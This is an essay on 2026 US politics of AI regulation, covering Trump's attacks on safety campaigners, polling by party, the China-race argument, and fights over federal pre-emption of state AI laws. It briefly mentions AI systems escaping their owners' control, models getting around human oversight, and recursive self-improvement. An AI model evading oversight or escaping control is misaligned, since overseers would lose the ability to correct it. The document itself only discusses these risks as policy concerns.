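These posts gave supporters three reasons to stop backing limits on AI. If the danger is a hoax, there is no need for limits. If limits help China, they may be a mistake even if the danger is real. And once the president has called the campaigners traitors, agreeing with them in public becomes risky for anyone who depends on his goodwill, whatever that person thinks in private. This risk should affect a Republican candidate far more than a voter filling in an anonymous survey.

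The posts were also a much harder test than Trump's backing for Stargate in 2025, because he was now telling his supporters that opposing AI was disloyal. Miller had asked the National Conservatism Conference to treat the developers of superintelligence as traitors to the nation, and a year later Trump was calling people on Miller's side traitors.

### The activists

The best-known activists on the populist right did not back down. Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reported that Bannon appeared alongside Sanders in Washington on 15 September, where both argued that unchecked AI was dangerous and that the government was moving too slowly. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was also on the programme. Bannon had not arranged the event in reply to Trump, since Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, announced it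 early on 14 September. But he could have withdrawn, and instead he publicly shared a stage with a socialist senator just after the president had blamed a conspiracy.

Joe Allen argued against AI to a hard-right audience in Dallas on 9 September, a few minutes before Trump took the stage elsewhere in the city. He said data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" who had already broken out and invaded other companies (Smith, 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). The speech oddly combined a populist complaint about immigrants with something close to what AI safety advocates fear, AI systems that escape their owners' control. Listeners who took the point about control, rather than just enjoying the comparison to immigrants, would have a reason to worry about AI no matter who owned the company.

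Humans First was also still campaigning for stronger guardrails a month after the posts, as Gold reported.

dr_s had allowed for a few people who stuck to their principles, and would probably not have been surprised by any of this. Bannon and Allen are also unusually difficult to move. Both have spent years telling an audience that AI is dangerous, and would look foolish if they now called it a hoax. They are easy to keep track of, too, because they talk for a living. A pastor who signed the letter in May and quietly dropped the subject in September would not have made the news, so the activists who did make it may be steadier than the rest.

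### Candidates and officials

The Republican politicians who disagreed with Trump were mostly running for something, and most of them disagreed about data centres.

Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, went furthest. He said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up, and he also wanted a one-year moratorium on new data centres in his state. Reporters rightly presented this as a break with Trump, but Basu had reported the remark early on 14 September, before the worst of the posts, so it is less telling than what Rogers did afterwards. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, used Trump's statements to argue that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted. Rogers had not publicly replied by 18 September, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026).

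Senator Susan Collins of Maine spoke after the posts, but more mildly, saying she wanted to balance AI's promise against its risks. Hashim and colleagues count her statement as a departure from Trump's message, though someone who opposed any ban on superintelligence could have said the same thing.

Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for the utilities they use. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said that the data centre companies had dug their own grave, which Stan calls an unusually direct break with a president of Abbott's own party. Neither position has much to do with superintelligence. For example, a company could satisfy Husted by paying its electricity bills and still train any model it wanted.

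Even a political committee funded by Trump was attacking a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centres. Its staff evidently didn't think the voters they needed had adopted the president's view.

Others stayed closer to him. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium, repeating Sacks's argument that the companies could slow down on their own, though he also proposed a summit with Trump and the heads of the laboratories. Ken Paxton, the Senate candidate in Texas and a long-standing critic of Big Tech, is a good example of the ally dr_s worried about. He had sued social media companies and wanted to restrict chatbots for children, but he said nothing about the safety risks the AI companies were describing.

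Some Senate Republicans were already working on the larger risks. Basu reported that Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", while John Thune, the majority leader, was pursuing a narrow bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Any such bill would still need to survive Trump's veto.

These are only a handful of politicians, and journalists looking for a split in the party were likely to pick the ones who disagreed. Still, their behaviour is consistent with electoral self-interest. A Republican in a close race needs voters who dislike Trump, and dropping one of his unpopular positions is an easy way to appeal to them. That would make such candidates useful allies in October of an election year but much less predictable after the election. A candidate who had adopted the cause to win over independents might also drop it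 if independents lost interest, because this kind of support depends more on the polls than on Trump or the danger of superintelligence.

### The voters

On 15 and 16 September, just after the "traitors" posts, a poll asked 1,007 likely voters, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Among Republicans, 73% chose safety and 18% chose innovation, compared with 80% and 10% among Democrats. The published results, *Trump and AI* (2026), don't name the pollster, which makes it harder to judge whether they had an interest in the answer. The poll used online panels, weighted the sample by factors including education and 2024 vote, and reported a margin of error of 4 points for the whole sample. The margin for Republicans alone would be wider, perhaps 7 points if there were about 350 of them, but sampling error could not plausibly turn 73% into a minority.

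The other answers suggest that many Republicans didn't know Trump's position, so this may not be the rejection of him that it appears to be. Only 42% thought he put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. On his handling of AI policy, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. The same Republicans gave him 77% approval for his job overall. His approval on AI was lower mostly because many had no opinion.

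A leader's position can't influence supporters who don't know it. A Republican who believed that Trump cared most about safety could choose safety and still feel loyal to him. "Safety" is also the kind of abstract word Sunstein warned about, because almost everyone can support it without agreeing on what it requires. Someone who chooses it might be thinking of bioweapons, children, or superintelligence.

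On the more concrete subject of data centres, a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters found that 61% opposed building them to power AI, including 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats. Stan uses this to show that the opposition isn't a Democratic invention, and 47% is enough to show that. But it is less than half of Republicans, and the Times published its findings on 15 September, so most of the interviews probably took place before the posts.

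The October poll is the least favourable to AI safety advocates. CNBC found that nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies "to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Another 27% sided with the advocates and favoured a pause. Of the questions pollsters asked that autumn, this one comes closest to asking about a prohibition, and it separates MAGA supporters from other Republicans, which the September polls did not.

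These figures don't show a collapse from 73% to 27%, because someone can put safety first and still think that companies should carry on while Congress writes the rules. The first option also mentions regulations, which may have made it more attractive to people who want some limits but not a halt. MAGA supporters might have given the same answers in August.

To know whether Trump changed anyone's mind, one would need a question that the same pollster put to similar Republicans before and after the posts. No such pair seems to exist. The nearest candidates all differ in wording, sample or both:

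| Date in 2026 | Pollster | What the poll asked about | Answer on the right | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Future of Life Institute | Government testing of AI models before release | 79% of Republican voters in favour | Kahn |
| 10–11 June | AI Policy Institute | A "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release | 64% of Republicans in favour | Star-Telegram |
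| Published 15 September | New York Times/Siena | Building data centres to power AI | 47% of Republicans opposed | Stan |
| 15–16 September | Not named | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 73% of Republicans chose safety, 18% innovation | *Trump and AI* |
| October | CNBC | Continuing to develop advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, or pausing | Nearly 55% of MAGA supporters for continuing, 27% for a pause | Political Wire |

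The June figure, from the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, is useful because the AI Policy Institute asked the question about a week after Trump signed an order ruling out compulsory review. Most Republicans still favored a formal review. But many may not have known about the order, and the question didn't specify whether the review would be compulsory.

Opinion among all Americans seems to have been steady. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds were opposed in late August, before the posts. In CNBC's October poll, 63% didn't want a data centre nearby. But a national average could easily hide a change on the right. If MAGA supporters were a fifth of the sample and 10% of them switched sides, the national figure would move by only 2 points.

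Answers to CNBC's poll questions on data centres suggest a limit to Trump's influence. He had promoted data centres for more than a year and a half, and in August he wrote that communities opposing them "want to be backwards and poor". Even so, 40% of MAGA supporters opposed having one within 10 miles of their home, and only 29% supported it. People who expect higher electricity bills or noise nearby have their own reason to disagree with him. Superintelligence doesn't affect a particular neighbourhood in the same way, so Trump's supporters may be more willing to take his word on it.

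Few voters seem to have been thinking much about AI. KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reported a week before the posts that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about AI. But in polling cited by Hashim and colleagues, AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that mattered to voters. People could worry this way for years without writing to a senator. Their worry could also fade quickly once the parties regularly argued about AI and more Republicans learned which side Trump was on.

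Even a perfect pair of polls from August and October would have been hard to interpret, because Trump called the danger a hoax in the same week that the people building the technology said it was real. If his posts had lowered Republican support for a pause by 10 points and the companies' warnings had raised it by 10, the polls would have shown no change.

An experiment like Barber and Pope's would avoid this problem. A pollster could tell a random half of a sample of Republicans that Trump considers the warnings a hoax, then ask everyone whether they support a prohibition on superintelligence. Both halves would have seen the same news, so a difference between them would come from the reminder. With about 400 Republicans in each half, the pollster would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. A third group could read that Trump calls the warnings a hoax and that Bannon disagrees,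 which would show whether the activists' persistence keeps any ordinary supporters in the coalition.

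## What happens when the question becomes a race with China

A Trump supporter may reject his claim that the danger from AI is a hoax but still accept his claim that limits on AI please China. Someone making the China argument can agree that AI corrupts children, takes jobs and enriches people who despise ordinary Americans, offer no remedy, and say that everything would be worse if China built superintelligence first. A coalition member who is persuaded may dislike AI as much as before and still oppose slowing it down.

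### Why warnings can backfire

The argument is much more effective against some reasons for opposing superintelligence than against others. An ally might want nobody to build it but prefer that America build it rather than China, scoring the outcomes 10 if nobody does, 4 if America does and 0 if China does. If America stops, there is some chance *p* that China stops too, and otherwise China builds it. Stopping then scores 10*p* on average, while carrying on scores 4 if America is sure to win, so the ally should support a halt only if *p* is above 0.4.

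An AI safety advocate considers an American superintelligence as bad as a Chinese one, so any chance that China would also stop is enough reason for the United States to stop. Someone who thinks superintelligence is wrong in itself may refuse to weigh the outcomes this way.

Suppose campaigners persuade the ally that superintelligence would be the most powerful technology ever made, but not that it would escape control. The ally becomes much more afraid of a Chinese superintelligence and lowers its score to −10. Stopping is then worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 4 only if *p* is above 0.7. Warning about AI's future power, which advocates might expect to help, has made this ally harder to keep. The scores are invented, but the threshold rises whenever an ally comes to fear a Chinese superintelligence more and an American one no more than before.

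Many Americans seem to worry more about the people who will use AI than about AI itself. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. If the danger comes from the people using AI, it matters a great deal who has it.

### The Politico poll

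A poll for Politico that month asked about both the danger of AI and the race with China. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, while AI executives' warnings and Trump's replies were in the news. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

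Those who had voted for Trump in 2024 were not much less worried than those who had voted for Kamala Harris:

| Answer | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 60% | 70% |
| AI is good enough, so pause development to reduce risks | 44% | 58% |
| Continue building powerful AI because of its benefits | 40% | 28% |

Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought destruction almost certain. But 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk and only 44% wanted a pause, so at least 16% saw the risk and still didn't choose a pause. Among Harris voters, that figure is at least 12%. Trump voters also favored a pause by only 4 points, a lead that chance alone could produce if about 650 of them took part.

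In the pause question, people weighed risks against benefits but did not have to choose between a pause and the lead over China, as they did in another question in the poll. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk to humanity. They were split even though a majority think AI might destroy humanity. Politico found that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

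### How much the lead matters to each party

The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* gives the clearest figures by party. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026 and asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. It was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including those who lean toward each party. Another 14% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said it was not too important or not important at all.

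That 20-point gap is unusual. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that earlier in June, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. The widest partisan gap in that survey was 11 points. In a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but they disagreed more about competing with other countries (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). An opponent who wants to separate the coalition's right from its left would therefore do better to talk about China than to argue that AI is safe.

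Age may matter as much as party. Of Americans aged 65 and over, 56% told Pew that leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older voters are also the most worried about AI, with 73% of those aged 65 and over more concerned than excited in the AI Policy Institute's survey. If the two samples are comparable, at least 29% of older people hold both views. They are the natural audience for the argument that AI is harmful but America must still win the race.

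Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. This could make people afraid to stop, but it should also make a joint halt more attractive. In the earlier calculation, carrying on was worth 4 because America was certain to win. If America has only an even chance, and China wins otherwise, carrying on is worth 2, and the ally should accept a halt when *p* is above 0.2 instead of 0.4. Advocates could tell nationalists that an agreement is worth more when their country might lose the race.

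### How wording changes the answer

Other pollsters have found clearer support for caution than Politico did, even when the question mentioned China. Hashim and colleagues cite a September poll in which 60% of the electorate thought the United States should "slow down AI development to make sure it is safe", even if China got ahead. The wording implies that slowing down will make AI safe, which no one can guarantee. People who accepted that assumption had an easier choice than people who had to weigh a reduced risk against a possible defeat.

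The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a similar question about regulation in early April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead as a result. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned that risk. In a March 2025 survey, majorities in both parties supported stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive.

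The 2025 survey also found that a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, again across party lines. Swartz concludes that voters want both the lead and the rules, but would choose the rules if they had to. That is encouraging for AI safety advocates, though he reports majorities without percentages, so the margins may be small. Voters who favor rules may also still oppose a ban, since someone who would accept a six-month delay for safety tests might not accept a prohibition that lets a rival continue for six years.

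Support for caution is even higher when polls don't mention China. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, and 9% were opposed. In a Gallup poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans agreed that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the country developed AI more slowly.

Voters don't always split closely when a question mentions China. A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked them to choose between a careful approach to manage potential risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. But the question stated no downside to that approach, so a voter could pick it and assume that America would stay ahead anyway.

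It's hard to know how much of the variation comes from mentioning China, because these questions differ in many other ways. A survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, comes closer to isolating the effect. By mid-2024, it had asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

| | Before considering China | After | Change |
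|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer policies that limit rapid AI development | 66% | 50% | −16 points |
| Prefer policies that allow rapid development | 19% | 33% | +14 points |

Before China came up, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported limits. Afterwards, support for limits fell by about a quarter, and their lead over rapid development shrank from 47 points to 17. The project was open about how this result could be used, telling readers that the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions".

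The change is probably larger than a single news story would cause. People who are asked the same question again after hearing about a threat may guess that the pollster expects a different answer, and these respondents heard no counterargument. A real campaign, though, would repeat the message for months. Half the public still wanted limits after hearing the argument, which suggests that the China threat weakens a majority more easily than it reverses one.

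None of these surveys separates the populist right from other Republicans. By 2025, some populist leaders had heard the China argument many times and had worked out replies.

### Replies from the right

Michael Toscano gave the fullest reply at the National Conservatism Conference, where he said the government was asking families to sacrifice their future to beat China. He called this the message of "a barren life".

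The argument seems to be that the purpose of national wealth and security is to let people work, marry and raise children. If winning the race prevents them from doing so, the government has given up what it was meant to protect.

A China hawk would reply that losing the race could hurt the same children. Toscano's argument therefore depends on what losing would mean. If China merely sold better chatbots, American families might be happier without them, but they might not be happier if China used superintelligence to dictate terms to other countries. Someone convinced by both Toscano and the hawk could accept a compromise that kept AI out of schools and homes while the government built it for defence. That would address most of what Toscano said about families, but laboratories would still be working towards superintelligence.

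People outside the conference circuit have had the same thought. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told reporters that she didn't understand why competition from China should stop Americans from being "more humane" about AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported her remarks in its coverage of the AP-NORC poll.

Others on the right deny that the AI companies are racing on America's behalf. Miller told Palantir's Shyam Sankar that the AI industry was globalist and secular, and Bannon complained of people in Silicon Valley who say "we're a network and not really a country". If they are right, the United States does not win the race when OpenAI does. This argument suits nationalists because it gives them a patriotic reason to oppose the race. But it would lose its force if the government took over an AI lab, or if the populist right came to trust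 the people running one.

A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, goes further and questions whether there is a race at all. It compares American fears about AI to the domino theory, the belief that if Vietnam became communist its neighbours would follow. Americans fought a long war over that theory, and a North Vietnamese general later told Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, that it had been wrong. According to the commentary, today's equivalent is the belief that superintelligence is easy to control and that China wants it. If either part is false, there is less reason to hurry. Allies who accept the misalignment argument reject the first part, so they have a reason to halt whatever China intends. An ally who only doubts that China wants superintelligence would have to reconsider if Beijing announced a programme to build it.

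Nguyen reported that even the threat of Chinese dominance had not swayed the speakers in 2025 from these replies. But the ban's supporters would have to accept other things besides refusing to race.

### Whether nationalists would accept a verified agreement

A lasting halt needs China's agreement and some way to check that China is keeping it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while people kept using today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares runs. They don't assume that the two governments would trust each other, so they make verification central to the plan.

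Inspectors would probably have to count AI chips in both countries, so the United States would have to let them into its data centres. Even a nationalist who was content to see American laboratories close might find that hard to accept.

Public distrust of China is an obstacle to an agreement limiting AI, though perhaps a smaller one than it appears. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with such an agreement. But people don't need to trust a government that they can inspect. Under Reagan's 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union, Soviet inspectors were stationed for years outside a rocket plant in Utah, while Americans watched a factory in Votkinsk. Some conservative activists were furious with Reagan, but the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Russia later developed a missile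 that the treaty banned, and Trump withdrew from the treaty in 2019. A nationalist could conclude from this either that inspected treaties work for decades or that Moscow and Beijing always cheat eventually.

The best-known allies on the right have said much more about keeping technology from China than about making agreements with it:

- **Steve Bannon** helped launch a committee in 2019 to warn Americans about the Chinese Communist Party. The next year he joined an exiled Chinese businessman in proclaiming a state to replace it. Signing the Statement on Superintelligence did not require him to say how a prohibition would bind China.
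- **Josh Hawley** introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions, along with American investment in Chinese AI and joint research. Scientists who wanted to develop inspection methods with Chinese colleagues might have needed an exemption.
- **Humans First** has export controls and visa restrictions in its America First AI Policy.

None of the three seems to have said publicly whether they would accept a verified agreement with China, and their records make it doubtful that they would campaign for one.

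A senator's party doesn't reliably predict whether they would support talks with China. In May 2026, after Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced plans to discuss AI guardrails with China, Semafor asked senators for their views. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted a dialogue "just so there is some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department officer, was open to one but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who wrote the AI testing bill with Hawley, was the most sceptical. He wasn't sure China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to steal intellectual property. So an ally who wants tough rules at home may be among the last to support the international agreement needed to sustain a ban.

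Some treaty campaigners hope to persuade Trump himself. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Tech insiders are building bunkers* appealed to his pride as a dealmaker and urged him to reach a strong agreement with Xi Jinping, because competition was making people more likely to lose control of AI. Guerreschi runs a group named after the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The group has used more than 500 articles and videos to profile more than 15 influential people, including Bannon, and concludes that most are privately uncomfortable with an unrestrained race. Because this is a campaigner's reading of other people's private feelings, it shouldn't count as evidence that Bannon would support a treaty.

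If Trump did make a deal, much of the populist right might accept it. Barber and Pope found that his strongest supporters followed him whichever position he took, and a president known for toughness on China has less to fear from hawks, as Richard Nixon did when he went to Beijing in 1972. The loyalty that dr_s saw as the coalition's weakness could then help it.

The deals discussed so far have been modest. The May talks between the US and China were about keeping the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Bessent said that keeping America's lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead. Both governments could honour an agreement to keep models from such groups and still build superintelligence as fast as they liked.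 Even so, the two sides signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), published before Xi's September visit to Washington.

In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how this would work. Washington was also tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the time. The agreement at least shows that an America First president can make a deal with China about AI. But it is a weak test of whether his supporters would accept such deals, because this one didn't require them to give anything up or admit inspectors.

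### Export controls

Limits on selling advanced chips and other AI technology to China are the easiest China policy for the coalition to agree on. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on adversaries, while 49% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats wanted to coordinate AI standards with allies. If fewer than half of Republicans want to coordinate even with allies, an agreement with China would probably be harder to win support for.

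Each bloc can support export controls on chips for its own reasons. Nationalists want to stay ahead of China. Left populists may be glad to see the government overrule a rich chipmaker. AI safety advocates want fewer chips in places where nobody can monitor them, and more time before a Chinese lab could build something dangerous.

Campaigning for export controls can also lose advocates their allies. The argument most likely to persuade a Republican senator is that China must not catch up, but an AI company can use the same argument to ask for permission to build faster. In the earlier example, suppose that export controls raised the chance of China stopping from 0.3 to 0.5. That would be enough to win over the ally who needed 0.4. But if the campaign also made the ally more afraid of a Chinese superintelligence, so that the threshold rose to 0.7, the advocates would lose that ally even if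 they got the controls.

The controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. If China can't buy American chips, it has more reason to make its own, and foreign inspectors would find those harder to count. Supporters of the controls answer that China will not negotiate seriously unless it needs something. Julian Gewirtz, in an article that Hashim and colleagues recommend, argues that America must regulate AI at home before it can persuade China to cooperate. If he is right, strict export controls without any controls on American laboratories would look to Beijing like an attempt to win the race.

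AI safety advocates could try to avoid this by asking for controls that the United States would relax once China accepted inspections. Nationalists could support such a law for years without deciding whether they wanted a lead over China or an agreement with it, but if China accepted inspections, they would have to choose.

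## Why blocking a policy is easier than writing one

Allies can put off a choice like that for years if they only have to block policies. A nationalist and a trade unionist can reject the same bill because they dislike different parts of it. If they win, the law stays as it was, and neither has to ask what the other would have preferred. Writing a new law is harder because its supporters have to agree on whom it covers, what it exempts and what they will give up to get it. Sunstein's advice to agree on particulars is hard to follow because a law contains dozens of them, and each bloc judges them by its own reasons.

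The fight over federal pre-emption has involved both kinds of task. In 2025 the coalition helped defeat a proposal that would have overridden state AI laws and given nothing in return, but in 2026 it had to respond to a proposal that offered quite a lot in exchange.

### The moratorium of 2025

In spring 2025 congressional Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. They later changed it so that a state would have to drop its AI rules to receive federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was slowing American companies and helping China. Altman told Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, that it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025).

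The moratorium's opponents were defending different things. Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wanted to keep their states' power to legislate. More than 260 state legislators worried about deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination, according to StateScoop, and 40 attorneys general wanted to keep preventing harms they already knew about. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products with no accountability. AI safety advocates also objected that the industry would escape accountability for its products. Country musicians wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of an artist's voice. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the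 Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors among the opponents, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

Cruz tried to divide these groups. On the last weekend before the vote, he agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers. The musicians and many of the parents would have kept most of what they were defending. AI safety advocates had no exemption, so the ban would probably have blocked a state law on testing the most advanced models.

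The compromise lasted about a day. Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with a large online following, led an angry reaction from the populist right, according to *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws*. Critics also pointed out that the text still protected AI systems from any "undue or disproportionate burden", which might have made the exemptions worthless. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, citing problems with the language, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. Cruz complained that Trump had called the deal terrific, so Bannon was opposing a deal Trump liked more than a year before the two men disagreed publicly in September 2026.

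The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium shortly after four in the morning on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the entire budget bill, voted against removal. The result was less certain than the margin implies. Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, and he thought the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, opposed the moratorium but agreed that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. An opponent can therefore break up a blocking coalition by satisfying its members one at a time. This attempt failed partly because people who stood to gain little from the exemptions, such as Bannon, made it politically risky for Blackburn to accept them.

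The victory also had to be repeated. Congress dropped a similar provision from a defence bill that December, and within days Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the order also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard.

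### What the 2026 draft offered

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its terms. Large developers would have had to publish how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property. These disclosures would also have covered models used only inside the company, including the chance that a model would get around human oversight. Fines would have reached $1 million a day. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years, but not the power to regulate its use.

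Some invented scores can illustrate how allies who agreed about the moratorium could split over this. Suppose federal safety rules are worth 6 points to AI safety advocates, 1 each to child-safety groups and unions, and −2 to AI companies. Suppose also that losing the state laws is worth −3 to the advocates, −5 to the child-safety groups, −4 to the unions and 6 to the companies.

| Proposal | AI safety advocates | Child-safety groups | Unions | AI companies |
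|---|---|---|---|---|
| States lose their laws and get nothing | −3 | −5 | −4 | +6 |
| States lose their laws, and federal safety rules replace them | +3 | −4 | −3 | +4 |
| Federal safety rules, and states may go further | +6 | +1 | +1 | −2 |

Everyone in the coalition rejects the outright moratorium. The trade puts the advocates on the companies' side, against their own allies. If the bill lets states go further, the allies reunite, but the companies lose what they wanted and will probably fight it.

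The leading AI safety groups also rejected the trade. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called pre-emption a "generational mistake". His group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but did not think it justified stopping the states.

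### Leicht's objection

In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht likes the draft and thinks its safety gains were real. He attributes its rejection to two tactical decisions by the safety groups, which waited because they expected a better offer and committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the moratorium.

Leicht calls that alliance "almost impossibly broad". He argues that it is very good at stopping things but hard to use for anything else, because its members agree on so little. Most of them are child-safety groups, unions or populists, and he thinks they would never trade state laws for a narrow law on frontier AI (the most advanced models). A safety group that depends on such allies can't easily accept that trade either, even when it would make people safer.

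According to Leicht, ARI's campaign against Trahan ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked pre-emption to murders and school shootings, and one advertisement showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. He expects the damage to be mainly to later bills. A member of Congress who worries about losing control of AI, but disagrees with the unions about the economy or with campaigners about copyright, may decide to say nothing after seeing what happened to Trahan.

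One reply is that the draft took more from the states than it appeared to. *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter from Check My Ads and well over 100 other signatories, argues that nobody can separate development from use in the way the draft required. If a state forbids chatbots from helping people make bioweapons, a company has to comply mainly by training its models differently, and it could then claim that the state was regulating development. Critics of a California bill on children's chatbots had already complained that it would force companies to change how they trained their models. The letter adds that a company wouldn't need to win in court, because a state attorney general with a small budget might not dare to sue.

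Many interests depended on that point. The letter's signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, screenwriters, songwriters, environmental groups, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Steinhauser's alliance. They call pre-emption the heart of the draft and "the rest" wrapping. To someone who accepts the misalignment argument, the rules on catastrophic risk should matter much more than that. In this respect the letter supports Leicht, even if it is right about the law.

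People who cared mainly about catastrophic risk were an obstacle too, because they also thought the deal required giving up too much. The FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in late July, covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This pre-emption had no three-year limit. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, was reluctant to accept permanent pre-emption without getting "a lot in return", and noted that the bill did not require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. He was open to a deal but wanted better terms. ARI took a similar position in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The June draft hadn't satisfied the companies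 either. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry groups among that draft's opponents.

Waiting has also helped so far. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stronger state laws stand, the federal "floor" requested in the letter. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the outline also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without human help. On 18 November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state power to cap such self-improvement and to order emergency shutdowns. Such a cap looks very much like regulation of AI development, so California might have had to wait three years to enact one if Congress had passed the June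 draft.

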